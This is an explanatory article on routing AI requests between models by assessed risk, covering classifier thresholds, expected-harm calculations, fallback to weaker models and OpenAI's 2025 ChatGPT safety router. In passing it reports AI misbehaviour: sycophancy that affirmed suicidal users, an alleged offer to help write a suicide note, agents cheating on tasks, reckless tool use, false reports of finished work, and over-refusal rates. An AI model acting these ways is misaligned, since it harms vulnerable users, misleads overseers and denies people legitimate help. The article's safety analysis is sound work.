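# Routing Tasks Between Language Models by Risk

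## What is risk-tiered routing, and what makes one model safer than another?

In risk-tiered routing, software estimates how risky each request to an AI service is and uses the estimate to choose which language model will answer. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It produces text in reply to text, and increasingly also runs commands, edits files and sends messages on a user's behalf. Large AI companies operate several models at once, which differ in price, speed, ability and how they handle delicate or dangerous requests. Users may see all of these models as a single assistant.

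The router is the component that reads a request and selects the model to answer it. A tier is a level of assessed risk, together with the model and safeguards the company has assigned to it.

### What happens to one request

Suppose someone types "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" into a service with two tiers. Before any model replies, a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into categories, gives the message a score between 0 and 1, say 0.62. Classifiers are usually much smaller and cheaper to run than the models that write answers. Because the score is above the company's threshold of 0.5, the model in the high-risk tier writes the reply. A second classifier may then check the reply and intervene. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a document of test results published with the two models, describes classifiers that can either switch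 the conversation to a less capable model or end it.

A miss is a high-risk request that the router treats as low-risk, and a false alarm is a low-risk request that it treats as high-risk. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. At 0.7, the paracetamol question would have gone to the ordinary tier, but so would every dangerous request that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. A company that is more concerned about misses than false alarms sets a low threshold, and the safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that get flagged as a result. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, and it expects the classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

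A false alarm is a mistake in routing a request, while over-refusal is a mistake in answering one, where the model declines a harmless request or weakens its reply. The two often occur together, but a false alarm does little damage if the model in the high-risk tier answers well, and a model can over-refuse even without a router.

Researchers commonly grade a classifier by its AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen risky request higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. For example, suppose three risky requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four safe ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier ranks eleven of the twelve pairs correctly (it fails only on 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With the threshold at 0.5, it produces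 one miss and one false alarm. At 0.35 it produces no misses and one false alarm, and at 0.65 one miss and no false alarms. The AUROC is the same at all three thresholds because it measures only how well the classifier ranks requests. It doesn't reflect where the company set the threshold or how rare risky requests are.

A good AUROC in the laboratory also does not guarantee a good one in service, because the requests a system receives in use may differ from those the company tuned it on. This difference is called distribution shift. A classifier tuned on short English questions will still output a score for Hindi text or forty pages of pasted code, but a score of 0.5 may not mean what it did for the short English questions.

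Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MultiTurnRoute* that most routers look only at the current message, while 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with chatbots, run over several turns. In their example, a user describes COVID symptoms and then asks, "what should I eat?" A router that sees only the last message cannot tell that the question is about illness. Giving it the whole conversation doesn't reliably fix this, because a long block of earlier code can outweigh a short, unrelated question. They studied answer quality, but the same problem affects judgments of risk. For example, "How many would it take?" is alarming after a chat about pills but not after one about moving boxes.

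### From saving money to safety

Routing began as a way to cut costs. FrugalGPT, which researchers at Stanford described in 2023, tried a cheap model first, scored its answer, and paid for a more expensive model only if the score was too low. RouteLLM, from 2024, chose a model before any had answered, using a predictor trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers to identify which questions needed the strong model. Much routing research still aims to cut costs. Xue and colleagues' router picks the model with the highest value of (1 − λ) × predicted quality − λ × predicted cost, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 expressing how much the operator cares about money. It matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best rival router. The formula has no term for harm, so a correct and well-written answer to a dangerous question could count as a success.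 Routing became a safety measure in 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began moving sensitive conversations to models it expected to handle them more carefully.

### Three meanings of "risk"

If the paracetamol question comes from a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets, the danger is a bad answer, one that gives a wrong number, offers false reassurance or fails to advise calling for help. The sensible response is escalation, which means sending a risky request to a model expected to handle it more carefully, because a better answer here means less harm.

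If the same words instead come from someone who wants to poison a relative, a more helpful answer does more harm. Fallback addresses this by sending a potentially dangerous request to a less capable model, which can give less dangerous help. It would achieve nothing for paracetamol, because the leaflet in the box gives the maximum dose and any current model knows it. Fallback makes sense only where the stronger model has knowledge or abilities that the weaker one lacks, which is why Anthropic uses it in fields such as biology and hacking.

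So a router can't choose a model from a single risk score such as 0.62. If the risk is harm to the user, the message should go to a more careful model, which will often be a more capable one, but if the risk is helping a poisoner, it should go to a less capable one. The router needs to estimate the kind of harm as well as the amount, and in a case like this the wording of the message gives almost no evidence of the kind.

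Agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools, pose a separate risk because they can do damage that nobody can undo. The request "Clear out the old files on the server" contains no alarming topic, but an agent carrying it out could delete the only copy of a customer database. In its behavioural tests, Anthropic scores models on "reckless tool-use", meaning consequential actions that go beyond what the user asked for and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

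A router for agents has to judge actions by their consequences, which depend on what the action can reach, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the user asked for it. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics will flag a history student's question about nerve gas, though answering it changes nothing in the world, and pass a request to tidy a server, which could lead an agent to run a destructive command. The agent may issue that command at its fortieth step, long after the router has read the original request, so the check needs to happen immediately before the action.

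### Safety profiles

Risk-tiered routing assumes that the company knows which of its models is safer. This is hard to determine, because a model can be good at avoiding one kind of failure and poor at avoiding another. A model's safety profile is its measured rate of each kind of failure, such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones or misusing tools.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to standardize safety measurement, with five tests that span violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected its scores for six models, which newer ones have since replaced. The scores show how an average can hide a poor result on one test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a respectable 0.91 out of 1. It scored highest of the six on XSTest, which checks whether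 a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, and on a set of hostile prompts from Anthropic. But on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, it scored 0.65, against 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5. xAI's Grok-4 scored only 0.40 on HarmBench and still averaged 0.84, because it did well on the other four tests, as every model did.

Which of two strong models is safer can also depend on the type of risk. On AIR-Bench, a different safety benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 on content safety (0.88 to 0.83) but much lower on system and operational risks (0.81 to 0.98), according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Models can be compared across languages and media too, and *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages and includes tests with images.

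On December 1, 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the Safety Index, the newest attempt to measure model safety with a single number. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether models keep refusing when users try common tricks. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless requests on the same subjects. The score is a weighted mean of how often the model refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would rank first.

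The two halves are more useful to a router designer than the combined score, since a strict model and a permissive one can get the same total. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends on judgement or context, and it does not yet cover malicious tool calls, which are planned for later. It therefore mainly measures how much a model helps people with bad intent. It cannot show which model would look after the frightened parent best or which would wipe the server.

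Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally and without safety classifiers. This complicates comparisons between the two, because the open-model results are a fair picture of what a determined attacker would face but a less fair one of an open model that a company runs behind its own filters. Open models still seem to have a real safety problem, and it extends to agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with the open-weight ones faring worst.

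Escalating to the most capable model available would be enough if that model were always the safest. Anthropic's recent releases are a good test of whether it is. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same underlying model, the company's most capable at the time, with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos has looser restrictions for vetted customers. Anthropic tested the model on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts in front of every conversation) and with the one from claude.ai. The table shows the percentage of failures, so lower is better.

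| Model | Gave harmful help, bare | Gave harmful help, claude.ai | Refused harmless request, bare | Refused harmless request, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1, the newest and most capable of the four models, did worst on harmful requests and best on harmless ones. Adding the prompt cut its failures on harmful requests to roughly one-eleventh and moved it from last place to a near tie for first, while Opus 5 dropped to last. Sonnet 5, from a less capable line, gave harmful help less often than Opus 5 both with and without the prompt. A tier therefore has to include the safeguards as well as the model, because a page of instructions made more difference here than the choice between any two models in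 the table.

How bad the bare result is depends partly on what counts as harm. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection and then explained how to inject more safely. Many people who work with drug users would call that good advice. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

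The rest of the profile is just as mixed. In about 4,100 automated investigations per model, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 had done better on bare harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse a little more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepted claims of authority it couldn't check. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or report unfinished work as finished. It was also the most robust model Anthropic had tested on an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. An operator could reasonably prefer Mythos 5.1 for an agent that reads untrusted web pages and Opus 5 for a service whose users often claim special permission.

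Other releases also show no consistent link between capability and safety. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk (the danger from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnets.

Still, differences between models' profiles don't always make a router useful. The security firm Gray Swan publishes failure rates for each new model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, a single attempt to trick OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success, against 2.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. As agents on ordinary tasks, the three cheated in 0.8%, 1.1% and 8.0% of runs. Astra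 had the lowest rate on all three measures. If these were the only models available and the only failures that mattered, the company should send every task to Astra, because a router could only add mistakes by sending some tasks elsewhere.

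## When can routing lower total harm?

A router can reduce harm with a different set of models from Gray Swan's three. An operator can work out whether it would by multiplying a few numbers.

### Expected harm

The operator first sorts requests into task classes, such as medical questions, chemistry questions and commands that delete files. Expected harm is then

H = Σ n(c) × a(c, m) × f(c, m) × s(c)

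added up over every class c and every model m. Here n is the number of requests in the class, a is the chance that the router gives such a request to model m, f is the share of them on which that model fails, and s is the severity of a failure. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, likewise defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A router changes only a. It can't make any model fail less often, but it can change which model's failure rate applies to a request.

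Fairly broad task classes may be enough to get most of the benefit of routing. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions to 14 models and found 29 that the best single model got wrong and another model got right. Assigning one model to each of seven task types corrected 21 of the 29. Lee chose the assignments using the same questions that scored them, which inflates the result.

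Classes can also be too broad. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes a hypothetical cheap model that answers 99% of requests correctly but gets every question about one type of drug interaction wrong. If those questions are in a large "general" class, the model's failure rate is only 1%, and the formula assigns those errors the severity of an average mistake.

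### Sending risky requests to a more careful model

The figures in this example and the later ones are illustrative. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10,000 are high-risk. Its careful model fails on 2% of the high-risk requests and its cheap model on 20%. On the other 990,000 requests, the careful model fails on 0.01% and the cheap model on 0.02%. A high-risk failure counts as 100 units of harm and any other failure as 1. The router misses 10% of the high-risk requests and raises false alarms on 5% of the others.

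If the careful model answered everything, it would fail on 200 high-risk requests and 99 ordinary ones, for a total harm of 20,099. The cheap model would fail on 2,000 and 198, for a total of 200,198. The router sends 9,000 high-risk requests to the careful model, which fails on 180. The 1,000 it misses go to the cheap model, which fails on 200. Failures on ordinary requests add about 193, for a total of 38,193.

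The table adds two more routers and a cost for each option. The careful model costs 1.5 cents per request and the cheap one costs 0.06 cents, which match a hypothetical price list from Elbakoury and colleagues. These costs exclude running the router itself.

| Arrangement | High-risk failures | Total harm | Traffic on careful model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model only | 200 | 20,099 | 100% | $15,000 |
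| Cheap model only | 2,000 | 200,198 | 0% | $600 |
| Router, 10% misses, 5% false alarms | 380 | 38,193 | 5.85% | $1,442 |
| Router, 1% misses, 30% false alarms | 218 | 21,968 | 30.7% | $5,019 |
| Perfect router | 200 | 20,198 | 1% | $744 |

Adding the original router could remove about four-fifths of the harm for a company that now uses the cheap model for everything, but it would nearly double the harm for one that now uses the careful model. Even a perfect router causes slightly more harm than the careful model alone, because it sends ordinary requests to the cheap model, which is a little worse at those too.

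If one model has the lowest failure rate in every class, no router can do less harm than that model alone, whatever the numbers. Within a class, the chances a add up to 1, so the failure rate under routing is a weighted average of the models' failure rates and can't be lower than the lowest of them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves the equivalent for accuracy, that routing gains nothing exactly when the best fixed model remains the best choice whatever the router learns about the request. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) notes that expected harm is linear in the shares of traffic, so splitting traffic at random doesn't help either. A coin toss between the two models here would give an expected harm of 110,149, halfway between their totals.

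When a company has a model that is safest on every class, routing can only save it money. Elbakoury and colleagues give the saving as ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ), where ρ is the careful model's price divided by the cheaper model's and φ is the share of traffic sent to the careful model. With ρ = 25 and φ = 0.0585, using the careful model throughout costs about 10.4 times as much as routing. Routing saves $13,558 but causes 180 more high-risk failures, a saving of about $75 per extra failure. If preventing one of these failures is worth more than that, the company should use the careful model throughout.

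The real saving could be much smaller, because difficult requests are often long. In one example, 2% of requests go to the expensive model, and routing appears to cut costs by a factor of 16.9. If those requests use 100 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that providers charge for) as the others, the factor falls to 1.46.

The harm could also be larger than the table shows. Just over half of the original router's total comes from its 1,000 misses, and the calculation assumes that the cheap model fails on those as often as on other high-risk requests. But when a request is phrased so innocently that the router misses the risk, the cheap model may well miss it too. If the cheap model failed on 40% of the misses instead of 20%, the total would rise to 58,193.

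An operator can't assume that a router built to save money will send risky requests to the stronger model. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) tested RouteLLM, a 2024 cost router, at a setting that split traffic evenly.

In those tests, the router sent self-harm requests to the weak model 24 percentage points more often than ordinary requests of similar length, and harassment requests 32 points more often. It sent sexual and violent requests to the strong model slightly more often. In the formula, a router like this can give *a* its worst value where *s* is highest.

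### When the models' weaknesses differ

Routing can do less harm than the best single model only if different models are safest on different classes of task. Suppose model A gives dangerous advice on 2% of medical questions and makes a destructive mistake on 10% of file-management tasks, while model B has these two rates swapped. With 10,000 requests of each kind, either model alone fails 1,200 times. A router that picks the safer model 90% of the time reduces that to 560 failures, and a perfect router reduces it to 400.

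Bhatti and Vaddina give a way to check such a gain. The difference between a router's harm and a fixed model's harm equals the share of requests that the router moves to another model, multiplied by the average change in harm on those requests. Compared with using model A throughout, this router moves 9,000 file tasks to B, which prevents 720 failures. It also moves 1,000 medical questions to B by mistake, which causes 80 failures, so the net reduction is 640 failures.

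A router should therefore predict how much the models will differ on a request, which is different from how risky the request is. If both models would fail on a very dangerous request, moving it from one to the other doesn't reduce harm.

In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on multiple-choice questions with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The larger model got 68.9% right and the smaller 61.8%, but the smaller was right on 5.3% of questions that the larger got wrong. A router that sent the larger model the half of the questions where the smaller seemed most likely to be wrong scored 68.1%, less than the larger model alone. A router that predicted the difference between the models scored 69.4%.

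That is a gain of about 13 questions out of 2,600, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the larger model corrected the smaller one on 12.4% of all questions, but also that when half the questions were passed on, 55% of those were such corrections, which would be 27.5% of all questions. The experiment is better as an illustration of the argument than as proof of a gain. Real routers also tend to achieve little of the available benefit. The best one Shihab and colleagues tested achieved only 7.5% to 14.4% of it, depending on the benchmark.

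### Sending dangerous requests to a less capable model

In fallback, the less capable model is the safer one. Suppose the strong model gives harmful help on 50% of dangerous requests and the weak model on 5%. Without routing, 1,000 dangerous requests would produce 500 harmful answers from the strong model. If the router misses 5% of them, the weak model receives 950 requests and gives 47.5 harmful answers on average, while the strong model receives 50 and gives 25, for a total of 72.5. Even a perfect router would leave 50 harmful answers, because the weak model would give that many if it received all 1,000 requests. If the weak model also gave harmful help 50% of the time, the total would be 500 wherever the requests went.

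"Equally" has to cover both how often a model helps and how good its help is. Quality is the difference that matters in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), where the weaker model is Opus 5. Suppose the weak model complied as often as the strong one, but its help was only a tenth as useful to an attacker. Fallback would still cut the harm from the requests it caught by nine-tenths, because s would be lower even though f stayed the same. Severity would then depend on the model as well as the class.

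An operator can reduce the harm that remains after routing by adding a second fallback behind the first. Anthropic runs classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 too, and may pass potentially dangerous hacking requests from those models to the older Opus 4.8.

If misuse were the only harm, the company should give everyone the weak model, because it would cause 50 units of harm and routing would cause 72.5. The case for routing depends on the harmless users who would then get worse answers. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous requests arrive among 999,000 harmless ones, and a degraded answer does a thousandth as much harm as a harmful one. The weak model alone then causes 50 + 999 = 1,049 units of harm, and the strong model alone causes 500. A router with 5% false alarms gives 49,950 harmless users a degraded answer, which adds about 50 units to the 72.5 from misuse, for a total of about 122. Routing causes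 less harm than either model alone because the strong model does more harm on dangerous requests and the weak model gives worse answers to harmless ones.

With these error rates, routing is the best of the three options if one harmful answer is as bad as 117 to about 42,000 degraded ones. If a harmful answer is less bad than that, the strong model should answer everything, because false alarms do more damage than the misuse that routing prevents. If it is worse, the weak model should answer everything.

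Almost anyone would place the harm from help with a biological weapon far above that range. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so in effect the weaker model handles that whole class and the stronger one handles the rest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), under 5% of sessions involve any fallback.

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. In the example, cutting false alarms by 85% would reduce the harm of degraded answers from 50 units to 7.5. Total harm would fall if misses stayed the same, but Anthropic said only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

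Refusing flagged requests would remove the weak model's 47.5 harmful answers and leave only the 25 from misses, but the 49,950 harmless users would get no answer. If a refusal harms them more than about twice as much as a degraded answer does, fallback does less total harm. Anthropic considers a fallback answer a far better experience than a refusal.

### Should severe harm have a price?

All of these totals rely on an exchange rate, such as 100 minor failures for one serious failure. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, short for "risk-adjusted deployment efficiency", propose an objective that uses exchange rates for some harms and rules them out for others. Its first part is

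net value = U − λ × (computing + retries + human review + Σ p(k) × L(k))

U is the expected value of correctly completed requests, p(k) is the probability that a request leads to a failure of type k, and L(k) is the damage from that failure. The factor λ converts costs into units of value, and equals 1 if both are in money. The sum includes only failures whose damage can be given a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund or wasted staff time.

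The sum excludes severe harms, such as a serious clinical error. Instead, the operator must keep the probability of each one, p(k), below a fixed limit, ε(k). Delay, computing resources and exposure of private data also have limits. The operator rejects every system that breaks a limit, then chooses the remaining system with the highest net value.

Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from value instead of dividing value by costs, because a ratio favors systems that do very little very cheaply. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that correctly answers 20% of requests at 1 cent per request has a ratio of 20, while one that correctly answers 90% at 10 cents per request has a ratio of only 9. Their net values are $0.19 and $0.80 per request, so subtraction ranks the second system higher, as an operator would want.

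In the escalation table, a limit of 250 high-risk failures per million requests would rule out the original router, which has 380, however much money it saved. The router with a 1% miss rate would pass with 218, at a third of the cost of the careful model. If the limit were 190, even a perfect router would fail, and the company would need a better model, human reviewers or a narrower service. The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that operators who use the framework cause less harm.

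The main argument for hard limits is that putting a price on harm lets an operator accept severe harm whenever the savings are large enough. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) describes a router that works this way.

The router scores each option as (1 − w) × usefulness + w × security, where w is how much security matters for the request, and then subtracts a charge for cost. With w at 0.5, an answer rated 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for security scores 0.65 before cost, while one rated 0.6 for both scores 0.6. A large enough gain in usefulness can make up for almost any loss of security unless w is close to 1.

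Abbas and colleagues add that the people harmed often never agreed to the risk, and that operators have an interest in setting prices low and limits loose. They therefore want regulators, independent reviewers or affected communities to have a say in both. They also want each limit to hold for every affected group, so that a good average can't hide a high failure rate among, say, speakers of one language.

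One objection to a limit is that it implicitly puts a price on preventing a failure. Moving from the original router to the one with 1% misses costs $3,577 and prevents 162 high-risk failures, or about $22 each. Moving from there to the careful model costs another $9,981 and prevents only 18 more, or about $554 each. A regulator that sets the limit at 250 requires the first expense but not the second, so it in effect values preventing a high-risk failure at between $22 and $554. Leaving that value unstated makes the regulator's choice harder to criticize.

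A more serious problem is that severe harms don't affect the choice of system once they are under the limit. Suppose two systems are both under it, but one causes 240 high-risk failures per million requests and the other causes 20. RADE would select the first if it were a cent cheaper.

British safety regulation avoids this by combining limits with prices. The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* refers to three regions of risk, one of them unacceptable. A draft of HSE's principles in UKOPA (2004), a document from Britain's pipeline operators' association, rules out activities in that region whatever it would cost to stop them. For other risks, HSE allows cost-benefit analysis that puts money values on safety, though never as the sole argument. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. As a rule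 of thumb, nuclear inspectors start from a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

If a prevented failure in the escalation example were worth $100, the company would have to spend the $554 and use the careful model for everything under a factor of 10, but not under a factor of 2. This combination seems better than RADE's limits alone, because a company always has some reason to reduce severe harm further.

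Limits on individual requests have another weakness. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes it for moral rules in general. Suppose a rule forbids any act whose chance of causing a certain wrong exceeds some threshold, whatever the act's benefits. Two acts can each fall just below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them does wrong is above it. The rule then permits each act but forbids doing both. Setting the threshold at zero would forbid nearly everything, and applying the rule only when the wrong is certain would forbid almost nothing. For an AI service, the problem grows with the number of requests. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a severe harm, a million requests have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

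Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that such limits protect individuals, so risks to different people shouldn't be added together. This reasoning works fairly well for medical advice, where the person who asks usually bears the risk, although daily users accumulate more of it. It doesn't work for help with an engineered virus, because every request that might lead to one puts the same people at risk. For such harms, the limit has to apply to the service's total risk over a period such as a year, so the risk allowed per request has to shrink as traffic grows.

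## Does sending sensitive conversations to a more careful model help?

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages from distressed users to models it considered more careful. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, links the change to numerous cases in which ChatGPT agreed with users' delusions, and to a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with it. The chatbot allegedly offered to help with a suicide note, according to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*.

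Much of the concern was about GPT-4o. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an update in spring 2025 made it so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 became the default that August, people who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained that its successor was cold. Paying users could still select GPT-4o, so making the default model safer would not have protected those who did.

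### How the router worked

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would soon use this router for safety too. For example, when the system detected signs of "acute distress", a reasoning model would answer, whichever model the user had selected.

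OpenAI justified this routing by citing deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches reasoning models to think about safety rules before they reply. In its tests, these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate. This evidence is relevant but indirect, because a model can follow rules reliably and resist manipulation without being good at talking to someone who is suicidal.

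Testing of the router began in the last weekend of September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The router chooses a model for each message separately, and any switch is temporary. If someone planning a holiday with GPT-4o mentions that they no longer want to be alive, the router can send that message to a different model, which replies in the same chat. GPT-4o may then answer the next question about flights. ChatGPT tells users which model is active only if they ask.

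### What users objected to

Many subscribers were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their own "risk tolerance", and who complained of "silent overrides". Others said they felt patronized, or that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

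The most detailed complaint came from a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), whose *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using technical data that identified the model behind each reply. Some affectionate or playful messages went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", although nothing in them suggested distress. In one pair of messages, Lex asked ChatGPT to condense its last reply. The plain request went to the selected model, but the same request went to the safety model when it began with "That's amazing, Nexus", Lex's name for the chatbot's persona.

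This is a small sample from one person, and the two requests came at different points in a conversation, so earlier messages may have influenced the router. It still shows that the router sometimes switched models in response to messages that contained no sign of a crisis.

Whether those switches were false alarms depends on what OpenAI wanted to catch. Its September announcement gave acute distress as an example, while Turley spoke more broadly of "sensitive and emotional topics". In October the company listed emotional reliance on AI as one of its three main concerns, alongside psychosis or mania and suicide or self-harm. Affection for a named persona could be an early sign of such reliance, so the router may have been working as intended. But a user who had read only the September announcement could not have known that reliance was a concern. Lex's request that OpenAI publish the kinds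 of message that trigger a switch seems reasonable, although a very exact list would also help people get around the router.

Turley replied that the switching was similar to how ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models, and that the goal was always to give answers in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behavior. He explained why OpenAI switches models but not why it doesn't notify users when it does. Telling users only when they ask does little for those who don't suspect a switch, and because a switch can last for a single message, it may be over by the time they ask. A short label on the reply would be an easy fix, but it could make someone who has just confided in the chatbot feel that they had set off an alarm, so it would need careful wording.

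### The change to GPT-5 Instant

OpenAI changed the original design about a week after testing began. On October 3, 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, to recognize distress better, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the updated model performed as well on these conversations as GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model. The router therefore began sending such conversations to GPT-5 Instant whenever the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, so that help would arrive faster.

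If OpenAI was right about the two models' performance, this was a clear improvement, because a person in crisis got an equally good answer without the wait. People already talking to GPT-5 Instant now got the same model whether or not the router detected their distress, so the router could make a difference mainly for people who had chosen an older model such as GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

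Later that month, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives estimates of how common these conversations were and how much ChatGPT's answers had improved. The table combines the main results. A "poor answer" falls short of the behavior OpenAI wants.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
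| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Poor answers in automated tests, August GPT-5 | 73% | 23% | 50% |
| Poor answers in automated tests, October GPT-5 | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Reduction in real use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Reduction compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The shares are small, but 0.15% of weekly users is 1,500 people per million. The low rates help explain why ordinary emotion so often seemed to trigger a switch. If a router caught every message with signs of suicidal thinking but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would reroute about twenty ordinary messages for each one it flagged correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms.

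The large drop in poor answers in the automated tests probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations, but never on the same ones. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although neither is better overall. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to good and bad behavior to train the new model and to track its performance, and AI models did the grading. The new model may have learned what the graders look for as well as how to help people.

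The reductions in real use do not depend on hand-picked cases, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65% reduction could mean that poor answers fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and ten times as many people would be affected in the first case.

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of the three. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer poor answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They belonged to a network that advises OpenAI, and they agreed on only 71% to 77% of answers. Some disagreement is normal when experts judge how to respond to a suicidal person, but a single overall score leaves out these differences of professional opinion.

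None of these results measures the router's effect. OpenAI credits the reductions for psychosis and emotional reliance to the new version of GPT-5. For suicide and self-harm, it credits the new model together with "additional safeguards", so the effect of any one safeguard is unknown. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) also compares model versions, in this case two versions of GPT-5 Instant. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 87.4% to 93.3% on messages expressing an intention to self-harm. The updated model's accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

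The clinicians' comparison allows a rough estimate, because the router replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for many of the people it affected. Suppose the router caught 80% of the suicidal messages sent to GPT-4o. If GPT-5 gave 52% fewer poor answers to those messages, and the missed messages were no harder than the others, the router would have cut poor answers by about 42%, a large benefit for a group at serious risk.

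Moving everyone from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have achieved the full 52%, without the risk of a router missing sensitive conversations. So on suicide risk alone, GPT-5 was the best fixed model, and the case for routing depended on the value people got from GPT-4o in their other conversations. OpenAI stopped making that tradeoff when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

A better test of the router would be to take a sample of flagged messages, generate an answer to each from both the user's chosen model and the replacement, and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote each. Nobody in distress would have to receive the worse answer. The same clinicians could check a sample of unflagged messages for ones the router should have caught. This test would still not show how people react when a familiar chatbot suddenly changes its manner, which could matter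 a great deal to someone who confides in it.

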